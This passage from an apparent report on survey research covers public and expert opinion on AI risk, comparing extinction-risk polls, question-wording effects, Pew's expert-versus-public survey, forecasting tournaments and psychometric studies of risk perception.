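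Two polls from before the thread differ even more than the September ones. In October 2025, 53% of respondents called the destruction of humanity likely. In early summer 2026, 27% of registered voters told The Argument that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. No repeated survey suggests that fear halved in between. The wording may explain part of the gap, because some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean a catastrophe with survivors, which "extinct" rules out. The samples may also matter, because registered voters tend to be older than adults overall.

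Quinnipiac's poll is also the best recent evidence on trust in the people who give the warnings. Only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 74% had little or none. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human deaths sincerely believed it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If the two polls describe the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans both distrust these leaders and think their warnings are sincere. These views are compatible, since people may distrust AI leaders for continuing to build something those leaders believe could kill everyone.

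### Agreement and small numbers

Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. In an American experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions were, and about 57% of a second group agreed with the opposite statement. This tendency will somewhat raise the share of people who agree in any poll where they are asked to agree or disagree that AI threatens humanity.

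King's College London (2026) used such a format in April to survey 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom. It found that 41% agreed with "I am afraid of AI" and 28% disagreed. The survey also included favorable statements, which make it possible to check for agreement bias. Only 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity, and 39% disagreed. If people had been agreeing with everything, agreement with the favorable statements would have been high too, so most of the reported fear was not an effect of the format.

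The main extinction polls asked how concerned people were or how large they thought the risk was, so the tendency to agree with any statement is less of a problem for them. A milder bias remains, because respondents may assume that a pollster would ask about human extinction only if informed people took it seriously. YouGov's "impossible" option guarded against this.

Few people have practice judging very small probabilities. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Both figures accurately summarize the same answers, but a journalist could use them to write opposite stories.

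High numbers do not always express alarm. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that many people who answer "50%" mean that they have no idea. Suppose 900 people believe the chance of extinction is 1% and another 100 write 50% because they don't know. The average is

(900 × 1% + 100 × 50%) / 1,000 = 5.9%,

which is almost six times what everyone with an opinion believed. Medians resist this better than averages, though with enough such answers the median moves too.

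The way a poll describes AI can affect answers more than any of these. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. The two samples differed, and Rethink Priorities offered more answers on either side of neutral, which led fewer people to choose the neutral one. Rethink Priorities wasn't sure of the cause, but suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made people imagine something hostile.

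### Asking about a pause

Wording does not always matter. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly divided respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The first group saw only the question. The second first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third also read critics' reply that the appeal overstated the risks and threatened research that had enormous benefits.

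| Wording | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The case for a pause | 61% | 19% |
| Both sides | 60% | 20% |

(Rethink Priorities, citing the poll soon afterward, gave 58% for the bare question.) YouGov concluded that wording had little effect here, but the test could not have detected a modest effect. Each group had only about 330 people, so chance alone could produce a difference of about seven points between two groups.

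The circumstances of the survey seem to have mattered more than the arguments. YouGov's first poll, taken soon after the technology leaders published their letter, used the wording that gave the case for a pause and found 69% in favor. Support was eight points lower when YouGov used the same wording days later, but by then the letter was older news and the questions were in a different order.

Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives offered. When Rethink Priorities let people stay neutral, 51% supported a pause and 20% were neutral. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such policies, reported that just under two-thirds of Americans would support an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. A year later, Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits,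 and 48% chose to pause. Quinnipiac offered four options that month, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred a slowdown. Many people who support a pause when the alternative is full speed would apparently accept a slowdown instead. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### What people do about the fear

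Fear of extinction does not seem to keep people from using AI. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used the tools. Age may explain much of this gap, because young adults were among the most concerned and tend to use new software most. By 2025, regular users were less pessimistic than others about AI's effect on society, but that is a different question from extinction. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found in August 2026 that 48% of daily users were worried about AI. In the Yahoo survey of October 2025, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

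All of these surveys compare different people at one time. To learn whether fear makes people use AI less, researchers would have to follow the same people as their fears changed, and nobody appears to have done that for fear of extinction. Asking people what they intend to do is a weak substitute. In the King's College London survey, 48% said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, but 43% said they would use AI in future and only 26% said they would not.

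The best evidence on voting comes from The Argument, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. About 2% thought extinction was likely and did rank AI that high. Voters who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely to rank AI as a top-two issue, at roughly 7% compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else.

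The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Respondents could choose only two issues, so the survey missed anything a voter ranks third, and someone may rank AI low because they think the danger is distant or because no candidate seems able to address it. In AP-NORC's September survey, 39% said they trusted neither party to handle AI well. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compared the situation with abortion, where polls did not reveal how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it. His survey also came three months before Coxon's thread, and there seems to be no published evidence linking fear of extinction to the votes people cast in November 2026.

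There is even less evidence about protest. Campaigners have demonstrated outside AI companies' offices, but no representative survey seems to have measured whether fear of extinction led people to march, give money or write to a legislator. The closest evidence is about policy opinions. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people who considered extinction from AI within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause. The link with support for a federal regulator was too weak to rely on.

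No one appears to have measured how fear of extinction by AI affects mental health. In the Rethink Priorities data, daily worry was more closely associated with expecting net harm from AI than with believing in extinction. People may find it easier to dwell on losing a job, which they can imagine and perhaps prepare for. Researchers have gone further with climate change. In a 2021 study of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56% agreed that humanity was doomed, and 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. These are self-reports from an opt-in survey, not diagnoses, but a similar study of AI would at least show how common serious distress is.

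### A better question

A good survey would begin with the open question, before anyone had mentioned AI. It would next ask for the chance of human extinction from all causes, and only then for the chance from each of several causes in random order, with alien invasion among them as a check. The question about AI might read:

> What do you think is the chance that AI will cause the death of every human being before the year 2050?

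This question names one outcome, one cause and one date. The answer options should include very small probabilities, for instance "no chance", "less than 1 in 1,000", "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100", "1 in 100 to 1 in 10", "1 in 10 to 1 in 2", "more than 1 in 2" and "don't know". Anyone who gave AI a higher chance than all causes combined would show that they were guessing or had misunderstood the question.

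Feelings and actions need their own questions, preferably about a specific period. A pollster could ask people how many days in the past month they worried about extinction from AI, and whether during that month the worry made them lose sleep, stop using an AI product or contact a politician.

The answer scale would also cause a problem, because people take the middle of a scale to be normal. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When most of the options were for short periods, 16% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% when most were for long periods. A scale made up mostly of tiny probabilities would likewise lower people's estimates of the chance of extinction. The pollster could give half the sample a different scale, or let them write in a number, and report how much the results differed.

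Some respondents will still make up an opinion on the spot. Rethink Priorities called such answers "pseudo-opinions" and was using qualitative methods in a separate project to learn how people think about these questions. Asking a few dozen respondents to explain their answers would show whether they took "every human being" literally and what they imagined AI doing.

None of this requires an unusually large sample. If 2,000 randomly chosen people answered and 9% put the chance above 1 in 10, the sampling error would be about 1.3 points, and a second survey with the same wording could detect a change of about two points.

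## How far apart experts and the public are

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked the American public and people who work on AI the same questions about the technology. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. This is still the best direct measurement of the gap between experts and the public, although both sets of answers are now two years old.

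### How Pew found its experts

For the public half, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its randomly recruited panel between 12 and 18 August 2024. Nobody keeps a list of AI experts, so for the expert half Pew collected the names of everyone who had spoken or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. It identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States and had email addresses for 7,933 of them. The first 600 invitations brought very few replies, so Pew waited until the academic year had begun, rewrote the invitation and, after a trial, offered a $25 gift card. By the end of October, 1,013 experts had taken part, about 13% of those invited.

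The conferences included NeurIPS, a major research meeting in machine learning, but also a conference on fairness and accountability, a summit on AI in finance and a trade show for big data. So an "expert" could be someone who designs models, a law professor who studies discrimination by algorithms or a bank manager who spoke about buying software. People who speak at trade shows probably like AI more than people who study its failures, so a different list of conferences would have given different results.

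Nonresponse is a problem in both the public and expert surveys. Pew Research Center puts the public survey's response rate at 3%, counting people who refused to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can partly correct for this. Pew did not weight the expert answers because nobody knows the true make-up of the AI profession, and it warned that they represent only the experts who responded.

### Results by subject

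The gap was widest on work and the economy, and almost disappeared on elections.

| Expect a positive effect over 20 years | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| The United States as a whole | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 |
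| The news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

The public was most hopeful about medical care, but the share of experts who were hopeful was still 40 points higher. On elections, 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected harm, but experts look more pessimistic only because more of the public had no opinion. Among people who expected either benefit or harm, about 85% in each group expected harm.

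The public's uncertainty does not explain the gap on the question about the country as a whole. On that question, 16% of the public and 6% of experts were unsure, and a third of the public and about a quarter of experts thought the good and the bad would be equal. Among those who took a side, 79% of experts and 33% of the public were positive, a wider gap than the published one.

Experts and the public differed as much in their feelings about AI as in their predictions. Pew found that 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned. Three-quarters of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Experts have an obvious reason to expect a benefit, since they earn their living from AI.

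Experts and the public disagreed about how AI would affect the total number of jobs, but much less about some occupations. Pew Research Center reports that 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs overall. Yet 73% of each group expected fewer cashiers, and about 60% of each expected fewer journalists. Experts were far more likely than the public to expect losses among truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). They were also more likely to expect AI to increase the total number of jobs, though only 19% did. Many experts apparently expect new work to replace the jobs that disappear.

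Experts shared some of the public's concerns about AI. About seven in ten experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, a slightly larger share than among the public, and 55% of both groups were highly concerned about biased decisions. Similar shares of both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Most people in both groups worried that the government would regulate too little, and most had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. The 56% figure is therefore not evidence that experts support leaving the industry alone.

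The two groups also disagreed about how often Americans already use AI. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that nearly 80% of experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of Americans said that they did. The experts may be partly right, since people can use a spam filter or a map app without thinking of it as AI. But if "AI" means something broader to experts than to everyone else, the two groups' answers about its effects are not fully comparable.

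### Which experts?

Men and women among the experts differed more than men and women in the public.

| Expect a positive effect on the country | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 63% | 36% |
| Public | 22% | 12% |

Male experts and women in the public are 51 points apart, while female experts and men in the public are 14 points apart. Overall, 56% of experts were positive, which implies that about three-quarters of them were men. If the sample had included equal numbers of male and female experts, about half of the experts would have been positive, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33. The smaller gap would describe a mostly male profession poorly, but it would better show how much of the difference is associated with expertise and how much with sex.

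Where experts worked made more difference to their trust in companies than to their general optimism about AI. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% at universities. About the same share of university experts (60%) and the public (59%) had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

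A larger survey recruited researchers in a different way and found a level of optimism similar to Pew's. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 to learn whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" reflected what researchers think. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as many of each and 9% saw more risks. Only 4% of the people invited took part, though, so the agreement with Pew could be partly luck. In a German study, Philipp Brauner and colleagues also found academic experts more favorable than the public.

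Pew did not report separate results for people who work on AI safety, who are a small part of the field but issue many of the warnings. It also did not separate frontier labs from other companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, gives a rough idea of how those labs differ from universities. Academics were more skeptical than lab staff that AI could improve itself explosively, yet 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. People who accept the same danger can evidently disagree about how soon it will come. The interviewees were few and hand-picked, so their answers can't be used to estimate what percentage of the field holds each view.

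### Newer comparisons

No newer survey seems to compare experts with the public on the same broad questions. Pew Research Center surveyed only the public in June 2026. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI, featured the 50-point gap on jobs in its 2026 edition, but the numbers come from Pew's 2024 data.

The closest comparison comes from a panel started in 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organization that studies prediction. The institute puts the same forecasting questions to more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests) and some 1,400 members of the public. The first results, published that November, covered the speed of AI progress and its economic effects, not extinction. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of American working hours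 in 2030, while the median member of the public expected about 10%. Experts generally expected faster progress than the public did, but slower progress than the heads of the frontier labs expect. The public may therefore have lower hopes for medicine and the economy partly because it expects AI to have smaller effects, both good and bad.

Researchers may have moved closer to the public on what to do about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. The survey questions differed, and a majority for "slowing or stopping" could include very few people who favor stopping.

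### Extinction: who is calm?

Pew's closest question to extinction was whether AI would cause "major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Experts were less worried than the public, with 20% of experts and 35% of the public calling this extremely or very likely, and 46% of experts calling it unlikely. But major harm could mean a wave of fraud, and researchers asked about extinction itself have given less reassuring answers.

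Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI conferences since 2016. In 2023 she and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them and asked some for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Others answered the same question with a limit of 100 years, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The 2016 and 2022 rounds had also found a median of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction, so the typical estimate predates both ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023.

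Grace's team also asked a third group how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that appeared in YouGov's poll of the public.

Critics object to who ran the survey as well as to what it asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links AI Impacts to effective altruism and reports the complaint that asking about extinction in this way encourages the idea that AI could cause it. That complaint has some merit, and it applies equally to polls of the public. It is less clear that the surveyors' affiliations affected who replied, because the invitations revealed little about the survey's content.

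In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the surveyors defend their methods by comparing their 15% response rate with the 4% in the University College London survey. Fifteen percent is good for the field, but it still leaves a great deal unknown. About 40% of those who answered put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, the true share among all those invited would be

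0.15 × 0.40 = 6%,

and if they would all have given a figure that high, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey itself cannot rule them out.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a further survey round from AI Impacts in 2024, summarizes its respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Forecasters and specialists

Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute also asked skilled forecasters. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists estimated the chance of various disasters and then spent months trying, largely without success, to change one another's minds. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI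 specialist put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

The superforecasters' records come from questions about the next year or two, where they can learn from their mistakes, so their accuracy may not carry over to long-range forecasts. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's early predictions about AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI reached it that July. Both groups had badly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. However, participants who predicted near-term events well did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the check does not settle which of the long-range estimates is better.

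The sample of specialists was also biased, because the organizers found many of them through groups that work on existential risk, and people seldom join such groups if they think the risk is negligible. This selection effect is stronger among the field's leaders. In February 2026 the organizers of a private summit on existential security asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The 59 who let their answers be published gave a median of 25%.

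| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
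| American public, Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI | 2100 | about 15% | – |
| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The public's median estimate is higher than that of researchers or superforecasters, but lower than that of people who work on existential risk full time. Whether the public is more or less frightened than "the experts" therefore depends almost entirely on which experts it is compared with.

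The gap also depends on which members of the public are asked, and how. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put a version of Grace's question to people attending a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40% to 60% band. The question told them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers, but the main reason the answers were so high is surely that people chose to attend. Attendees who knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates before the talk as those who knew little.

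The Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Those asked in the usual way gave a median of 2%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in" some number. Their median was about 1 in 30 million. The difference between these two medians is far larger than any gap between experts and the public in the table. Nobody seems to have tried the same experiment on a large sample of AI researchers, whose 5% estimate might depend just as much on how the question is asked.

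### Why the average is three times the median

Journalists have reported Grace's result both as a 5% chance of extinction and as a chance of roughly one in six. Ten invented researchers show how both can be right. Suppose they answer

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%.

The median is 5%, because the two middle answers are both 5%. The mean is 164 / 10 = 16.4%. The two most worried people contribute 120 of the 164 points, and without them the mean would be 5.5%.

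Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. An answer can be at most five points below 5% but as many as 95 points above it, so very high answers can raise the average far more than very low ones can reduce it.

The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean, 16%, is the chance of disaster that someone would assign if they had no idea which researcher to believe and picked one at random to trust. But it gives a careless 70% as much weight as a careful one, and neither figure reflects how widely the researchers disagree, with estimates across nearly the whole range from "impossible" to "probable".

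People who ask chatbots hear a consensus that does not exist among researchers. When Kauk put Grace's question to 241 AI models in November 2026, the median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat what people have written, including the published surveys.

### What someone means by 10%

Two people can give the same probability of disaster and disagree about how the world works. One may think there is a 10% chance that the argument for disaster is sound, and that if it is, everyone will die. Another may think the argument is partly sound and that the outcome will depend on many decisions and accidents. One strong piece of evidence could move the first person's estimate close to 0% or 100%. The second person would revise their estimate by a few points at a time, and has more reason to think that careful policy will help.

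The period an estimate covers matters as much. If the danger is equal every year, a 10% chance over ten years means about 1.05% a year, because a 98.95% chance of avoiding it each year gives a 90% chance of avoiding it for all ten. A 10% chance over a century means about 0.1% a year. Someone who gives the ten-year estimate should be about ten times as worried about next year as someone who gives the century estimate, yet both would appear in a headline as 10%.

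Well-known estimates from individual researchers differ in the period, conditions and outcome they cover. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. OpenAI's Marcus Williams reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could accept Williams's figure and still be optimistic. One of the leaders at the February summit put the risk of extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a serious possibility.

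Researchers who give similar estimates of the risk of extinction may feel differently about it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Another researcher might regard a 90% chance of survival as good odds for such a powerful technology. A survey that collected only their estimates would not show this difference.

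### The Australian comparison with air travel

Noetel (2026), a psychologist at the University of Queensland, tried to measure a different gap, between the safety people expect from AI and the danger experts forecast. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, he reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of death in aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He concludes that forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, which he compares to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day.

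Noetel's article does not set out the calculation, but the medians from the 2022 tournament reproduce it closely. Take a world population of 8 billion and the 75 years to 2100. A 0.38% chance of extinction corresponds to

0.0038 × 8 billion = 30.4 million expected deaths.

The superforecasters' chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 2.13%. Subtracting extinction leaves 1.75%, and counting only the minimum of 800 million deaths gives

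0.0175 × 800 million = 14 million.

The total of 44.4 million, spread over 75 years, is about 592,000 a year, or 3,950 times the 150 deaths in aviation. The same calculation with the AI specialists' medians of 3% and 12% gives nearly 28,000 times, and Noetel's figure for AI experts is 30,000.

The arithmetic is reasonable, but the result of 4,000 is much less certain than it sounds. About two-thirds of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% estimate for extinction, on which the tournament's participants disagreed enormously. Using the specialists' estimates instead of the superforecasters' multiplies the result by seven. The aviation figure is also uncertain, and using the MIT estimate of one death per 13.7 million boardings lowers the multiple to about 1,800.

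Spreading the deaths over 75 years is also misleading. Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but no forecaster claimed that AI was killing 592,000 people a year. The forecasts describe a small chance of one enormous disaster, possibly late in the century, while airlines have a long record of actual deaths. Comparing the two by their averages is fair for some purposes, such as deciding how much to spend on prevention, but the average is a poor guide to how much danger people are in now.

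The public side of the comparison is even weaker. Few people know the death rate in aviation, and a respondent who wants AI to meet aviation standards may be thinking of inspections and licensed pilots. They may also have in mind AI that reads medical scans, not superintelligence. The 94% is good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe, but reading it as a demand for a particular death rate assumes knowledge that most of them don't have.

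Other questions in the survey state the risk directly, without reference to aviation. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The superforecasters, the least worried group in the tournament, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2%. Four in five Australians would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would even support a 50-year delay. Many respondents would not live to see the end of it, so some may have been expressing general caution without weighing the drawbacks.

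## Why experts and the public judge the risks differently

By the 1970s engineers could show that cars killed far more Americans than nuclear power did, yet many Americans feared the power plants more. Engineers often blamed ignorance, but psychologists in Oregon suspected that people meant more than the number of deaths when they called a technology risky. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns and nuclear power. Their method, the psychometric approach, is still a standard way to study risk perception.

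Psychologists asked participants to rate each hazard on nine seven-point scales, which measured things like how much people dread it and how well scientists understand it. Two factors, which later researchers usually call dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences between hazards.

### How a hazard gets its place on the map

In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 Americans (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). These participants ranked the hazards by risk in much the same order as the Oregonians had (a correlation of 0.83).

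| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Bicycles | Average hazard | Weight for dread | Weight for unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 1.82 | 2.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Immediate to delayed harm | 4.39 | 3.14 | 3.59 | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.59 | 2.22 | 2.99 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.47 | 2.29 | 2.40 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
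| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 5.42 | 4.32 | −0.88 | −0.34 |
| New to old | 3.73 | 6.42 | 5.33 | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Kills one at a time to many at once | 5.97 | 2.33 | 3.19 | 0.85 | −0.18 |
| Calmly accepted to dreaded | 5.28 | 1.61 | 2.84 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Never fatal to always fatal | 5.71 | 3.42 | 4.16 | 0.67 | −0.70 |

The scales overlap. People tend to dread hazards that they think are fatal (a correlation of 0.75) or able to kill many people at once (0.68). Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such overlaps, reduced the nine scales to two weighted combinations that kept 84% of the variation in the ratings. The last two columns give the weights.

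To place nuclear power on the dread axis, a researcher takes each rating, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the 30 hazards differ on that scale. For the "dreaded" scale the result is

(5.28 − 2.84) / 0.92 = 2.65,

and multiplying by the weight of 0.90 gives 2.39. The nine products add up to 9.6. Dividing by the sum of the squared weights, 3.3, puts nuclear power 2.9 standard deviations above the average hazard for dread. The other set of weights puts it 0.8 above average for unfamiliarity. Bicycles come out at −1.4 and −0.6, so people dread them less than most hazards and know them better.

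A hazard's position on this map can change. In 1978 nuclear power was extreme on both axes, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards for unfamiliarity.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread raised a hazard's overall risk rating, while unfamiliarity lowered it by about as much. Their list included familiar, deadly hazards such as handguns and smoking, and little-understood but mild ones such as food coloring. Newness alone therefore doesn't explain why people fear AI.

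*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, which would give it a similar profile to nuclear power in 1978. That description comes from the theory, not from people's ratings of AI on the nine scales. The Basel Risk Norms, a data set introduced in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, contain such ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including AI.

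Any single position for "AI" averages over very different things. Someone rating an AI that kills everyone would have to choose the extreme answer for fatality and for the number of people killed at once, and probably for lack of control, but might place a spell checker close to bicycles.

### The classic comparison and its critics

Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared experts with laypeople in *Rating the Risks* (1979). League members and students ranked nuclear power riskiest of the 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts thought surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the laypeople did. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, and had no relation to any of the nine scales. Laypeople's ratings followed annual deaths only moderately, and followed dread and lethality much more closely.

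Disaster was a large part of what laypeople feared. More than a quarter of respondents expected nuclear power to kill at least 100,000 people if the next year were disastrous. A government study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. The laypeople may have been wrong about the size of a disaster, but they were right that the death toll in an average year is a poor measure of the risk from a technology whose main danger is a single catastrophic accident.

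In 2001 the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing expert and public judgments of risk, and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The expert group in *Rating the Risks* had only 15 members, from fields as different as law, geography and biochemistry. They judged risks as varied as surgery and mountain climbing, and few people can be experts on both. In later studies the experts also differed from the laypeople in sex, education and other traits linked to risk judgments. In 2002 the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg went further and called the idea that experts think only about death rates an urban legend.

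Later work answers part of the criticism. Wright, Rowe and Fergus Bolger found that life insurance underwriters, whose job is to estimate risks of death, did only slightly better than students and shared their biases. But when Michael Siegrist and colleagues compared 46 nanotechnology experts with 375 laypeople in 2007, the experts saw less risk, and they were judging their own subject. Pew's survey of about a thousand AI specialists leaves little doubt that a gap exists for AI too. Rowe and Wright's other objection still applies. Experts and the public differ in many ways, so a gap between them does not show that expertise caused it.

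### Seventy-one scenarios

The most detailed psychometric comparison of expert and public views on AI comes from Germany. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. The peer-reviewed journal *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

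The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years, from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value, meaning whether the development would be good or bad if it came true. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so a likelihood score of 50 does not mean a 50% probability.

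| Experts / public | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 71 scenarios | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | 15 / −5 | −4 / −20 |
| AI diagnoses illness | 79 / 47 | 5 / 21 | 54 / 32 | 61 / 16 |
| AI drives cars by itself | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 55 / 22 | 50 / 4 |
| AI administers justice | −6 / −29 | 40 / 65 | 22 / −26 | −12 / −43 |
| AI knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | 9 / −22 | −63 / −47 |
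| Criminals misuse AI | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −62 / −27 | −92 / −66 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |

On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky, more useful and less bad than the public did. The experts still rated them slightly negative overall, though that average would have been higher if the researchers had chosen more scenarios about cures and fewer about criminals. The two groups agreed far more about which scenarios were better than others, with a correlation of 0.86 between their value ratings. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared experts with voters on 18 dangers and also found that the two groups ranked them similarly for likelihood and impact.

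The experts rated the risk higher than the public did in 17 of the 71 scenarios, including AI that writes the news, favors certain groups of people, watches behavior in public or determines warfare. The public saw more risk than the experts did when AI took over a task from a person, such as flying an aircraft or choosing a medical treatment.

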